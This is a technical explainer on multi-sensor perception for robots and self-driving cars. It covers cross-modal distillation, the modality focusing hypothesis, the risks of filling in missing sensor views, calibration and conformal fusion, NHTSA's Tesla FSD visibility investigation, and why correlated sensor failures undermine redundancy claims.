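The researchers compared the robot's accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the sensor's real signals. For the forces felt while shaking an object, the robot's accuracy was 34.4 percentage points lower when it predicted them from vibration alone, but only 7.6 points lower when it predicted them from vibration, sound and images together. In most cases, though, using several sensors was not significantly better than using one. Predicting forces from vibration was the easiest task overall, which makes sense because both arise from the same contact with the object.

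In this experiment, the sensor had no examples of the five categories, but people had still labelled the objects. The filled-in data was used only for training. At test time the sensor measured real forces, so it could distinguish categories that felt different.

*Sensor2Sensor* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) produces training and test data on a much larger scale for Waymo, the self-driving car company. Rare events such as crashes appear in many dashcam and internet videos but seldom in recordings from Waymo's own fleet. Sensor2Sensor converts one of these videos into what a Waymo car's eight cameras and LiDAR might have recorded.

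The model needs pairs of dashcam videos and full recordings of the same scene, and hardly any exist. The researchers therefore made them from about 100,000 ten-second recordings by Waymo cars:

1. They reconstructed each scene with Gaussian splatting, which represents it as many small coloured blobs in space, some of which move with the vehicles and people they belong to.
2. They placed a virtual dashcam in the scene and rendered its view, varying its height, angle, focal length and lens distortion to match real models.
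3. They paired this artificial dashcam view with the car's real camera images and LiDAR data.
4. They trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise step by step into realistic data, to generate the real recording from the dashcam view.

The images and the LiDAR data exchange information in every block of the model, so a generated vehicle appears in the same place in both. For video, the model also receives its own previous frame, so errors can build up. Training the model on its own imperfect output reduced this problem, but sequences longer than about 30 seconds still drift.

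The evaluation mostly concerned realism. The researchers used a bumper camera as input and compared the output with what the car's other sensors had recorded. The generated images had a Fréchet inception distance of 6.5 (lower is better), compared with 8.3 for X-Drive, an earlier generator adapted to the task. The generated LiDAR points were also about 13% closer to the real ones. When 26 people ranked results from dashcam videos, they put Sensor2Sensor's images first in 83% of cases and its LiDAR data first in 68%. Wang and colleagues also report that a vehicle detector performed comparably on real and generated LiDAR data, but they show only example pictures and give no detection scores.

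A LiDAR detector trained on such data would take its categories from a camera in another car. This is also a weakness for rare events, because the model has to infer the LiDAR shape of, for example, an overturned lorry from the video and from what it learned about ordinary scenes. If the fleet recorded few or no overturned lorries, training did little or nothing to correct the model's errors on them.

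### The modality focusing hypothesis

Cross-modal transfer sometimes works well and sometimes barely at all, and a more accurate teacher doesn't guarantee a more accurate student. Xue and colleagues trained a network to label each pixel of indoor colour images. Without a teacher, it scored 46.4% mIoU. A colour teacher with the same score raised it to 48.0%, while a teacher that used colour and depth and scored 51.0% raised it only to 47.8%.

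Their explanation starts with the features that decide the category. Let d₀ be the number of such features that appear in both sensors' data, d_a the number that only the teacher's sensor records and d_b the number that only the student's sensor records. The shared proportion is

γ = d₀ / (d₀ + d_a + d_b)

The modality focusing hypothesis is that a student network benefits more when its teacher's predictions depend more on features that both modalities share. Xue and colleagues give the example of a video in which a guitarist is visible and a violinist plays off-screen. A sound network can teach a video network to recognise the guitarist, but its violin predictions only hinder the video network's training because nothing in the picture corresponds to them.

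The cleanest test used artificial data in which the researchers knew which features were shared. They compared an ordinary teacher with one that had access only to the shared features. The table gives the student's accuracy, with the teacher's own accuracy in brackets:

| Shared proportion γ | No teacher | Ordinary teacher | Teacher with shared features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 59.3% | 59.5% (89.7%) | 61.0% (64.8%) |
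| 0.50 | 67.6% | 67.9% (89.6%) | 70.3% (73.4%) |
| 0.75 | 76.5% | 76.5% (89.7%) | 77.7% (79.4%) |

The restricted teacher always produced the better student, even though it was less accurate itself. Similarly, with real depth images, an ordinary depth teacher raised the colour student's score from 46.4% to 46.9%, while a teacher trained to label both depth and colour images with one set of weights raised it to 47.9%. The two teachers had almost the same score themselves, but the second had presumably learned to rely more on what depth and colour images have in common.

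The remaining evidence is harder to interpret. On recordings of emotional speech, Xue and colleagues ranked the sound teacher's features by how much shared information they seemed to carry. The image student's accuracy was 77.2% with the complete teacher, 78.3% with the lowest-ranked features switched off, and 42.7% with the highest-ranked ones switched off. The large drop fits the hypothesis, but removing those features may simply have ruined the teacher. The gain is more direct evidence, but it was only about one point, and it was about as small in three tests on a larger collection of videos.

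Xue and colleagues also prove a theorem for linear networks that choose between two categories. It gives an upper limit on how badly the student imitates the teacher on the training data, and the limit shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. However, the theorem assumes that the two sensors' data become more alike as γ rises, and it doesn't cover accuracy on new data.

New data can make a large difference. Daher, Wang and Mielle (2025), in *D-CAT*, transferred knowledge between sensors for recognising human activities. Their student learns from true labels and also aligns its internal features with the teacher's:

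L = L_labels + λ · c · ‖**M**_student − **M**_teacher‖

**M** summarises the features in the attention layer, and λ sets the weight of the alignment. The factor c is 1 if the teacher classified the example correctly and 0 if it didn't, so the student skips the teacher's mistakes. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how many of the detections are correct and how many of the real cases the network finds. In each cell, the first score is without transfer and the second with it:

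| Student | Teacher | People also in the training data | Unseen people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion sensor | Video | 0.893 → 0.967 | 0.522 → 0.450 |
| Video | Motion sensor | 0.954 → 0.925 | 0.508 → 0.597 |
| Motion sensor (coughs etc.) | Sound | 0.205 → 0.256 | 0.250 → 0.249 |
| Sound (coughs etc.) | Motion sensor | 0.745 → 0.670 | 0.482 → 0.578 |

With familiar people, transfer from video and sound helped the motion sensor, but transfer in the other direction didn't help. With unseen people, the pattern reversed. The sensors and activities were the same in both tests, so a shared proportion that depends only on them can't explain the reversal. Daher and colleagues suspect that some networks had memorised particular people. Video and motion data can share features that identify an activity as one person performs it. These features transfer well between sensors but don't help with anyone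 else.

The numbers are uncertain because the video data came from ten participants, so the test on unseen people probably included only a few. The results also depended on the weight λ. At a tenth of its usual value, video teaching slightly improved the motion sensor's score on unseen people, to 0.534.

Skipping the teacher's mistakes didn't always help either. This filter raised the motion sensor's score on familiar people from 0.914 to 0.967, but lowered the sound network's score on unseen people from 0.636 to 0.578. The filter also needs true labels to find the mistakes. A student that has only the teacher's labels has to rely on the teacher's confidence, which is high for a systematic error such as labelling every tram a bus. With several teachers, a system can learn to give noisy sensors less weight in the common target, but this won't remove an error that all the teachers make.

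### "Red" without colour

A student can learn to give the teacher's label in ordinary scenes without learning to tell the category's members from other things. It has learned to tell them apart if its answer changes when the property that decides membership changes and everything else stays the same.

For traffic signals, that property is colour, which camera C doesn't record. If every signal that A and B label is vertical with red at the top, nothing in the student's training distinguishes the rule "top lamp lit" from recognising red. Soft labels don't help, because the colour teacher assigns nearly all the probability to one class for each signal, and the student learns to do the same. Like the class prototypes in M²-Occ, what the student learns describes a typical member of the category.

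A horizontal signal has no top lamp. The student still outputs an answer, but its training never covered this case, so the answer may depend on incidental details such as the shape of the housing. If the test contains few horizontal signals, these errors will barely lower the overall accuracy, as happened with the reversed lamp order.

The modality focusing hypothesis requires care to apply here. Xue and colleagues define decisive features as those that determine the label. The grey camera shares none with its teacher, because colour alone determines whether a signal is labelled red. Lamp position only correlates with colour in the training data, but a score computed on similar data would still count it as a shared feature.

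Testers can check for this ability with matched pairs. They could photograph a signal with its top lamp lit red, then replace that lamp with a green one of the same brightness and photograph the signal again. A colour camera's network should change its output, but C's network can't, because it receives two identical images. A similar test for a LiDAR network that learned "pedestrian" from camera boxes might compare a pedestrian with a post of equal height. That network could pass, because the LiDAR measures the difference in shape.

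Adding horizontal signals to the training data would help C if they all had red at the same end, because the student could then learn a second rule for horizontal housings. But if some had red on the left and others on the right, in otherwise identical housings, a lit left lamp could mean either colour. The two signals would be metamers for camera C, and it could not learn to tell them apart from any number of A's and B's labels.

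## When filled-in content is plausible and wrong

Camera C's network labels a grey signal "red" because the top lamp is usually red. A network that rebuilds a missing camera view also relies on the usual case, but over a much larger area. It uses patterns from its training to fill in whatever the working sensors don't determine. The result can look right but omit a pedestrian or add one who isn't there.

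### An empty lane and a rare pedestrian

Suppose the rear camera has failed on a car that is about to reverse, and the system has to fill in the lane behind it. Take 1,000 scenes in which the remaining sensors give exactly the same readings. In 980 of them the lane is empty, and in 20 a pedestrian is standing in it. Let the true value be 1 with a pedestrian and 0 without. A network that gives the answer *u* in all these scenes has an average squared error of

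0.02 (1 − *u*)² + 0.98 *u*² = (*u* − 0.02)² + 0.0196

The error is smallest at *u* = 0.02, the mean of the possible scenes. This number is the probability of a pedestrian, and a planner could use it. If the penalty is 1 for waiting and 1,000 for a collision, the average penalty for reversing is 20, so the car should wait. But a reconstruction network outputs features instead of a probability, and as with M²-Occ's pedestrians, the mean of those features is so close to empty road that a detector will usually find nothing there.

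A generative model draws one of the possible scenes instead of averaging them. If it has learned the odds perfectly, it puts a pedestrian in about 20 of the 1,000 scenes. It has no information about which scenes really contain one, so its pedestrians match real ones only by chance:

| Way of filling the gap | Pedestrians found | Pedestrians missed | False pedestrians | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
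| Mean, reported as "empty" below 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.0196 |
| One random draw per scene | 0.4 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 0.0392 |

The random draw has twice the squared error of the mean, but it probably looks better because each draw is a sharp, complete scene. It would also tend to do better on a measure of realism such as the Fréchet inception distance.

Drawing many scenes and counting how many contain a pedestrian would recover the 2%, but it takes a lot of draws. Ten draws have an 82% chance of containing no pedestrian, and 200 draws still have a nearly 2% chance. The count also depends on how common pedestrians were in the training data. If they were rarer there than on the present street, each draw is too likely to have no pedestrian.

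### Missing bicycle parts and generated depth maps

Object detectors can report an expected object even where the image shows it is absent. DelftBikes, a 2021 dataset, consists of photographs of bicycles with missing parts. Detectors marked some of these parts where they would normally be. Those detectors were older, so their error rates may not apply to current ones. But the photographs at least showed the empty spaces, while a rebuilt view has no measurement to contradict a wrong guess.

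Newer generative models produce more detailed guesses. Ye, An and colleagues (2026), in *MODUS*, describe a single network that converts between 15 kinds of data, including colour images, depth maps, edges and text. It generates depth maps by flow matching, which starts from random noise and moves it step by step towards a finished map. In training, the researchers add noise to a compressed version **x** of a real example, and the network learns to predict the direction **ẋ** in which the noisy version changes at time *t*:

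L = E ‖**v**(**x**_t, *t*) − **ẋ**_t‖²

This is also a squared error, but it applies to the direction of each step. Different starting noise can therefore lead to different finished maps, and the output isn't a blurred average.

MODUS receives each input image in two forms. One encoder extracts semantic features, which describe the content at a high level, and another produces reconstruction latents, which preserve enough detail to rebuild the image. Ye and colleagues write that both contribute to faithful output. The semantic features of a street might indicate a row of parked cars but not their number or exact outlines. A generator with only these features would have to fill in both, and several versions could look equally convincing.

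A network trained with a common method of sampling noise levels sometimes generated a map of surface directions when it was instructed to generate a depth map. Ye and colleagues found that the early steps usually determine what kind of map appears, while the later ones mainly improve its visual quality. Sampling all noise levels equally during training reduced this confusion. A clean, sharp map therefore suggests that the late steps went well, but is little evidence that the early steps produced the right kind of map.

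MODUS can also use a generated map as input for the next one. If the first map shows a car that doesn't exist, the second may well show it too.

### Counting errors inside the gap

The scores published for M-BEV, M²-Occ and SafeMap combine missed objects and false ones in one number, averaged over the car's whole surroundings. They therefore don't show how often rebuilding a view causes either error.

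M²-Occ's IoU of 6% for pedestrians without the rear camera, for example, could reflect very different behaviour. Suppose pedestrians occupy 100 voxels. A network that marks 6 of them and nothing else has an IoU of 6/100, or 6%, and would rarely warn of a pedestrian. A network that marks 50 of them and 733 empty voxels has an IoU of 50/833, also 6%, but would raise false alarms all the time.

Averaging over all directions hides even more. The 70° gap behind the nuScenes car is about 19% of the circle. If objects are spread evenly and the detector finds 80% of those outside the gap but only 20% of those inside it, it still finds 68% overall.

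Researchers can test filled-in content directly without new recordings, because when they simulate a failure by withholding a camera's images, the dataset still contains labels for the objects in that camera's view. They could count the missed objects and false detections in that view, first with the view left blank and then with it rebuilt. They could also compare the detections there with the labels of a different, randomly chosen scene. If the detections matched those labels almost as often as they matched the correct labels, the network would mostly be placing objects where objects usually are.

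### Why confidence often stays high

Wrong guesses would do less harm if the system's confidence fell when a sensor was missing. A detector's confidence is well calibrated when it matches how often the detector is right, so about 70% of the objects it detects with a confidence of 0.7 are real. This is unrelated to the geometric calibration of the cameras.

Most classifiers turn a score z_k for each category into a probability with the softmax function:

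p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Only the differences between the scores affect the result. Scores of 4 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "post" give 95% for "pedestrian", whether they come from two sensors or one. The formula has no term for the amount of evidence, so the network has to learn to produce closer scores when it has less evidence.

A network can't learn to be less confident about filled-in features if they look just like measured ones. Suppose the system is right about 95% of objects with measured features and 60% of objects with filled-in ones, and that a tenth of all objects have filled-in features. A network that can't tell the two kinds apart gives both the same confidence. The best single value is the average, 91.5%, which is well calibrated over the whole test but more than 30 percentage points too high for objects with filled-in features.

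Modality dropout gives the network examples of missing sensors, and a blank or a flag lets it recognise them. But engineers usually judge the trained network by accuracy alone. Moayedikia (2026), in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, reviewed methods for handling missing modalities and found none that measured whether confidence remained calibrated. Temperature scaling, a common correction for miscalibrated confidence, divides all scores by a constant that engineers fit on held-out data. If no sensor is missing from those data, the constant can't compensate for one that fails later.

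### Conformal fusion

Moayedikia's own method, Modality-Conditioned Conformal Fusion (MCCF), returns a set of possible categories that should grow when sensors are missing. It begins by giving each modality its own output layer, which produces a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each of the K categories. From these amounts it computes a probability p_k and an uncertainty *u*:

p_k = (e_k + 1) / (Σ_j e_j + K)

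*u* = K / (Σ_j e_j + K)

A missing modality contributes no evidence, which on its own would mean *u* = 1 and equal probabilities for all categories. MCCF combines the evidence from two modalities, *a* and *b*, with Dempster's rule:

e_k = e_k(a) e_k(b) / K + e_k(a) + e_k(b)

If *b* is missing, its evidence is zero and the rule returns the evidence from *a* unchanged, so MCCF doesn't need to fill anything in.

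Suppose a system has to decide whether an object is a pedestrian or a post. The camera gives 8 units of evidence for "pedestrian" and none for "post", and the LiDAR gives 3 and 1. Together they give 23 and 1, so the probability of a pedestrian is 24/26, or 92%, and *u* is 8%. If the camera fails, only the LiDAR's 3 and 1 remain, so the probability falls to 67% and *u* rises to 33%.

The full system also adds evidence from a layer that processes the fused features of all modalities. Those features come from the same sensors, so the rule partly counts the same evidence twice. The probabilities may therefore still be too high, though the conformal step corrects for this on average.

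For this step, engineers set aside labelled examples and group them by which modalities are present. For each example they calculate how poorly the model's output fits the true category *y*:

*r* = 1 − p_y + λ*u*

The constant λ sets how much the uncertainty counts. If a group has 100 examples and the target is 90%, MCCF uses the 91st smallest score as that group's threshold. For a new input, it returns every category that scores at or below the threshold for the modalities present.

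In the example, suppose λ is zero and the threshold is 0.4 with both sensors and 0.7 with LiDAR alone. With both sensors, a category needs a probability of at least 60%, so the set contains only "pedestrian". With LiDAR alone, it needs only 30%, so the set contains both "pedestrian" (67%) and "post" (33%).

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new example is exchangeable with the 100 set aside, meaning that any order of the 101 examples is equally likely, its true category's score is equally likely to have any of the 101 ranks. The chance that it is no higher than the 91st smallest of the other scores is therefore at least 91/101, or just over 90%. This holds in every group, however bad the neural network is, though a bad network produces larger sets.

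The term λ*u* raises the scores of all categories equally, so with a positive λ, more uncertainty about an input oddly makes its set smaller, other things being equal. When a sensor is missing, the sets grow mainly because that group has a separate threshold.

### Measured coverage and its limits

Moayedikia reports that MCCF kept its target coverage, the share of sets that contain the true category, for every combination of modalities. The gap in coverage between complete and incomplete inputs was also much smaller than in a version of the same network that used one threshold for all groups. Accuracy did not measurably drop.

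The tests used artificial data with four modalities, images of digits paired with spoken digits, and video clips labelled for sentiment or humour. None involved driving. The artificial test set had only 500 examples for 15 combinations, or about 33 each, so the coverage measured for one combination in a single run could easily be off by 5 points. The digit test had more than 3,000 examples per combination, which reduces this error to about half a point.

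The guarantee requires the examples set aside to be exchangeable with the test examples. An early version of the experiment on artificial data broke this requirement because the software generated new category centres for each part of the data. Driving data could easily have the same problem if engineers set the thresholds in clear weather and the car then drives into fog. Coverage can then fall below the guaranteed level by up to the total-variation distance, which measures how much the probabilities differ between the two situations. With a distance of 0.3, a 90% guarantee becomes 60%.

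The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of sensors. The twelve sensors of the nuScenes car have 4,095 possible combinations with at least one sensor working. Moayedikia recommends about 100 examples per group for stable thresholds, so covering every combination would require about 410,000 labelled examples, spread evenly over combinations that rarely occur. Engineers could merge similar groups, but the guarantee would then apply only to each merged group as a whole.

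A system can meet its coverage target and still miss every pedestrian behind the car. In that example the lane was empty 98% of the time, so a system that always returned the set "empty" would have 98% coverage, well above a 90% target. Engineers could also group the examples by true category, but they would need enough labelled pedestrians hidden in gaps to set a threshold for them. MCCF also only classifies an input it is given, so if a detector finds no object in the gap, MCCF has nothing to assign a set of categories to.

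MCCF also requires each modality to be marked as present or absent, so a camera that is sending images counts as present even if low sun has washed them out.

### Glare, fog and dust on the road

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating this kind of unnoticed degradation in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and that the driver must supervise. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). By the time it closed that stage on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal.

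Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect degraded camera performance. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to recognise common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting.

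These findings document a system that kept driving on degraded images without warning the driver in time. They concern an alleged defect and come from crashes that NHTSA selected because something had gone wrong. They don't include drives on which FSD detected glare and gave a timely warning, so they don't provide a failure rate. They also don't establish what the network computed for the part of the road the cameras couldn't see, so we can't conclude that it filled in an empty lane.

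NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. Electrek (2026) describes this as the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), an article on a crash of 13 October 2026, describes the investigation as still under way.

Tesla told NHTSA that an update to the degradation software, which it began developing in June 2024, might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that what it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation from glare. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had earlier defended removing radar. In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation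 Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, he wrote that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. It also asked whether public claims about FSD are accurate, including Musk's statement that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gives Tesla six more weeks, until 23 September, to answer eight of the requests, including those about the radar document, photon counting and the individual crashes. Tesla's full answers do not appear to be public.

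Several of NHTSA's requests concern the trade-off between missed degradation and false alarms. The agency asks how many correct and false detections two versions of the degradation software made, and how much time passes from an obstruction's first appearance to its detection, and from detection to the alert. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime.

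Tesla's reasons aren't known, but a calculation with invented numbers shows why a designer would be tempted to soften such an alert. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and the software detects 90% of those minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 1,000 minutes it gives about eleven alerts, of which ten are false. Raising the threshold or making the alert quieter would annoy drivers less, but it would also make them more likely to miss the correct one.

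## Why agreement between dependent sensors is weak evidence

If glare blinds a camera and the software doesn't detect this from the images, conflicting readings from another sensor can still reveal the fault. Partly for this reason, engineers fit more sensors than a machine strictly needs. But extra sensors add expense, take up space and use power. To avoid this, Gunasekar, Qiu and Yang (2020) argued in *Low to High Dimensional Modality Hallucination using Aggregated Fields of View* that a reliable method of predicting one modality from another could replace the redundant sensor.

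### Continuing and checking

Redundancy lets a system continue after a sensor fails and check a sensor that may be wrong. Continuing requires only a usable output, but checking requires a second report that could differ from the first when the first is wrong.

Gunasekar and colleagues tested whether a system could keep working after it lost its colour images. They trained a network to predict colour images from depth images, then removed the real colour images. A classifier that sorted objects into 51 classes was right 97.8% of the time with real colour and depth, 53.2% with depth alone and 92.4% with depth and predicted colour. When the task was to label every pixel of an indoor scene, the mIoU in the same three conditions was 32.1%, 26.1% and 28.6%, so the prediction recovered about two fifths of the loss. The prediction adds no information about the scene, so the large gain in the first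 test suggests that the depth-only classifier made poor use of its input. The gain is still useful to a robot that has to finish its task.

A colour image predicted from depth data is a weak check on the depth sensor. Suppose the sensor is faulty and misses a box standing in a corridor. The network computes its colour image from the sensor's output, so that image will probably show an empty corridor too, and a monitor comparing the two will find that they agree. Gunasekar and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness: if someone repaints a wall, the network keeps predicting the old colour.

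While the colour camera works, a mismatch between its image and the colours predicted from depth is evidence of a fault, because the two come from different sensors. Once the prediction replaces the camera's image, there is no colour measurement left to compare it with.

Gunasekar and colleagues also added predicted colour to a system in which both real sensors were working, and the mIoU rose from 32.1% to 34.4%. The gain must come from the extra processing and training, because the prediction is not an independent third source of evidence.

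### Three cameras and one lamp

Suppose cameras A, B and C each identify the colour of a traffic signal correctly 90% of the time, and red and green are equally likely. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

Now suppose C loses its colour and the system gives it A's label. A and C then always vote together, so the majority always matches A, whatever B reports, and is right 90% of the time.

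Leaving C out would be better. A and B disagree in 18% of cases, and A is right in only half of those. With two votes, the system can detect the tie and slow down or wait for another frame, but C's copied label turns the tie into a two-to-one majority.

Copying also changes what unanimous agreement means. A camera reports "red" nine times as often when the lamp is red as when it is green, so each independent report of "red" multiplies the odds by nine. Three of them give odds of 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. A copy adds nothing:

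| Where the three labels come from | How often all three agree | Odds that they are right | Errors when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent cameras | 73% | 729 to 1 | 1 in 730 |
| A and B, with C copying A | 82% | 81 to 1 | 1 in 82 |
| A, with B and C copying A | 100% | 9 to 1 | 1 in 10 |

A system that assumes independence would calculate odds of 729 to 1 in all three cases. In the last case, it would predict an error rate of one in 730, but the actual rate would be one in ten. Dependence makes agreement more frequent as well as less informative, so cameras that rarely disagree aren't necessarily reliable.

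Partial copying also greatly weakens the evidence. If C takes A's label in a random tenth of the frames and measures independently in the rest, the odds fall from 729:1 to 388:1. If it copies in half the frames, they fall to 140:1. A view rebuilt from neighbouring cameras is a partial copy of this kind, mixed with what the network learned in training.

### Counting a measurement twice

When cameras, cars or roadside units exchange estimates, they can create copies that nobody intended. Suppose unit A estimates that a lorry is 20 m away, with a variance of 1 m². It sends the estimate to unit B, which can't see the lorry and later sends the same estimate back. If A takes this for a new, independent measurement, it applies the usual rule for combining two variances V_a and V_b:

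1/V = 1/V_a + 1/V_b

The variance drops to 0.5 m². If A's latest estimate makes this round trip ten times, the calculated variance halves ten times, to about 0.001 m², which corresponds to a typical error of 3 cm. The real error is still about 1 m, because no sensor has taken a new measurement since the start.

A system can avoid double-counting evidence by recording which measurements went into each estimate and using each measurement only once. This is practical for a handful of units but much harder in a large network or after feature fusion.

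In 1997, Julier and Uhlmann published a method for this situation, covariance intersection, which doesn't need to know how two estimates are correlated. Let **x**_a and **x**_b be two estimates of a position, and let **V**_a and **V**_b be their covariance matrices, which extend the variance to several dimensions. The combined estimate is

**V**⁻¹ = ω **V**_a⁻¹ + (1 − ω) **V**_b⁻¹

**x** = **V** [ω **V**_a⁻¹ **x**_a + (1 − ω) **V**_b⁻¹ **x**_b]

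The system chooses the weight ω, between 0 and 1, to make **V** as small as possible, for instance by minimising the sum of the variances. Because the two weights add up to 1, combining an estimate with a copy of itself leaves the variance unchanged, so the lorry's variance stays at 1 m² however many times the message circulates.

The rule never produces false confidence if the two inputs are honest about their own errors. In one dimension the proof is short. If the inputs have errors e_a and e_b, the combined estimate has the error

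e = V [ω e_a/V_a + (1 − ω) e_b/V_b]

The square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares. The expected squared error is therefore at most

V² [ω/V_a + (1 − ω)/V_b] = V

The correlation between e_a and e_b appears nowhere in this argument, so the result holds for any correlation.

This safety makes the estimate less accurate when the sensors are in fact independent. For a single quantity such as a distance, the smallest V comes from giving the more accurate sensor all the weight, so a second sensor never improves the estimate. Combining two independent sensors with a variance of 1 m² each could reduce the variance to 0.5 m², but covariance intersection returns 1 m². It does better when the sensors are accurate in different directions. Suppose a camera locates a car to within 10 cm sideways and 2 m in distance, and a radar locates it to within 2 m sideways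 and 10 cm in distance. Covariance intersection gives an error of about 14 cm in both directions, compared with 10 cm for the rule that assumes independence.

We can apply the same weighting to the traffic signal by giving each camera's odds of 9 to 1 a weight of one third. Three agreeing cameras then give combined odds of 9 to 1, which is correct if B and C are copies of A but far too cautious if all three are independent. The combined odds can still be overconfident if a sensor understates its own errors, whether by accident or because an adversary controls it.

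### Failures that coincide without copying

Two sensors can fail together even if neither receives anything from the other. Suppose each of two channels fails with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The definition of correlation gives

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two channels each fail with probability p = 0.001 and their failures are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), both fail in one case in a million. A correlation of 0.01 raises that to about eleven in a million. When one channel has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is then 1.1% instead of 0.1%.

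Ordinary weather can produce a correlation of this size. Suppose there is fog 1% of the time, and each channel fails in 3% of foggy cases and 0.07% of clear ones, independently of the other channel within each kind of weather. Each channel then fails in about 0.1% of all cases. Both fail together in about 9.5 cases per million, nearly all of them in fog. That is almost ten times the rate expected if their failures were independent overall.

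### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced the same question with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that people are experimenting with it again now that language models have made code easy to produce. The expected reliability depends on the assumption that programs written independently also fail independently.

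*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

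Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. But more than one program failed in 1,255 cases, when only about 126 such cases would be expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Version 8 failed in 323 cases, and version 20, written at the other university, failed in all of them. If their failures were independent, less than one shared failure would be expected.

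The students had made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of 0° and forgot 180°. As one explanation, Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are difficult for everybody. Fog similarly makes the case harder for both channels in the example above.

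The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to other applications. They conclude only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. The programs also all received identical inputs, whereas a camera and a radar receive different ones. This difference is the basis of the best-known argument for redundant sensors in cars.

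### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, separates its sensors into a camera channel and a radar-LiDAR channel, each of which builds a complete model of the surroundings. In *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), the company describes two fleets of test cars, one driving on cameras alone and the other on radar and LiDAR alone. It argues that the sensors in an ordinary fused system only complement each other, because a single model depends on all of them.

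Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compared the two channels to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket and asked how likely both were to crash at once. In SlashGear's *Watch the video Mobileye says casts doubt on every other autonomous car project*, he answers that the probability is in all likelihood the product of the two phones' separate crash probabilities. The company's safety methodology multiplies probabilities in the same way to calculate the chance of missing a critical object.

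Mobileye's *True Redundancy* claims that if one channel fails, the car can continue on the other, while a car with low-level fusion has to stop driving immediately. This is plausible for channels that can each drive a car alone, but the claim about low-level fusion is too general. BEVFusion was almost useless without LiDAR, but UniBEV, which also fuses features, kept more than half of its mAP.

Mobileye says that separate channels also need less validation data, tens of thousands of hours for each channel instead of hundreds of millions for a fused system. According to an article carried by MacSurfer, if each channel makes a serious error less than once in 30,000 hours, both should do so in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. (The exact product is 900 million.) If the hourly errors have a correlation of 0.01, both channels fail together about once in three million hours, which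 is 300 times as often. At p = 0.001, the same correlation made joint failure only eleven times as likely. A given correlation matters more when failures are rarer, because p² shrinks faster than ρp.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Mobileye researchers, requires only approximate independence, meaning that joint errors occur at most *c* times as often as the product of the individual error rates predicts, for some modest constant *c*. The paper concedes that fog, rain and snow affect both cameras and LiDAR, but argues that the errors differ, since a camera may miss a real object while a LiDAR reports one that isn't there. That is reasonable, especially since the second channel includes radar, which fog hardly affects. But the argument depends on the value of *c*, and in the 30,000-hour example, a correlation of only 0.01 makes *c* about 300.

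The rule for combining the channels also matters. If any one of three sensors can trigger braking, the car misses fewer obstacles but brakes needlessly about three times as often, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*, a report from a 2025 trade show. Mobileye's more recent design therefore arranges its subsystems so that the system fails only when at least two of them fail. How much this helps again depends on how often two of them fail together.

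### What it would take to prove independence

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimate that engineers would need at least 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames to show directly that a car's perception causes fewer deaths than human drivers do. Two independent perception channels would reduce this to 52 million frames, but a correlation of just 0.01 between the channels would raise it to 37 billion. At €0.775 per frame, their lowest estimate, labelling would cost about €40 million with independent channels and €29 billion with correlated ones.

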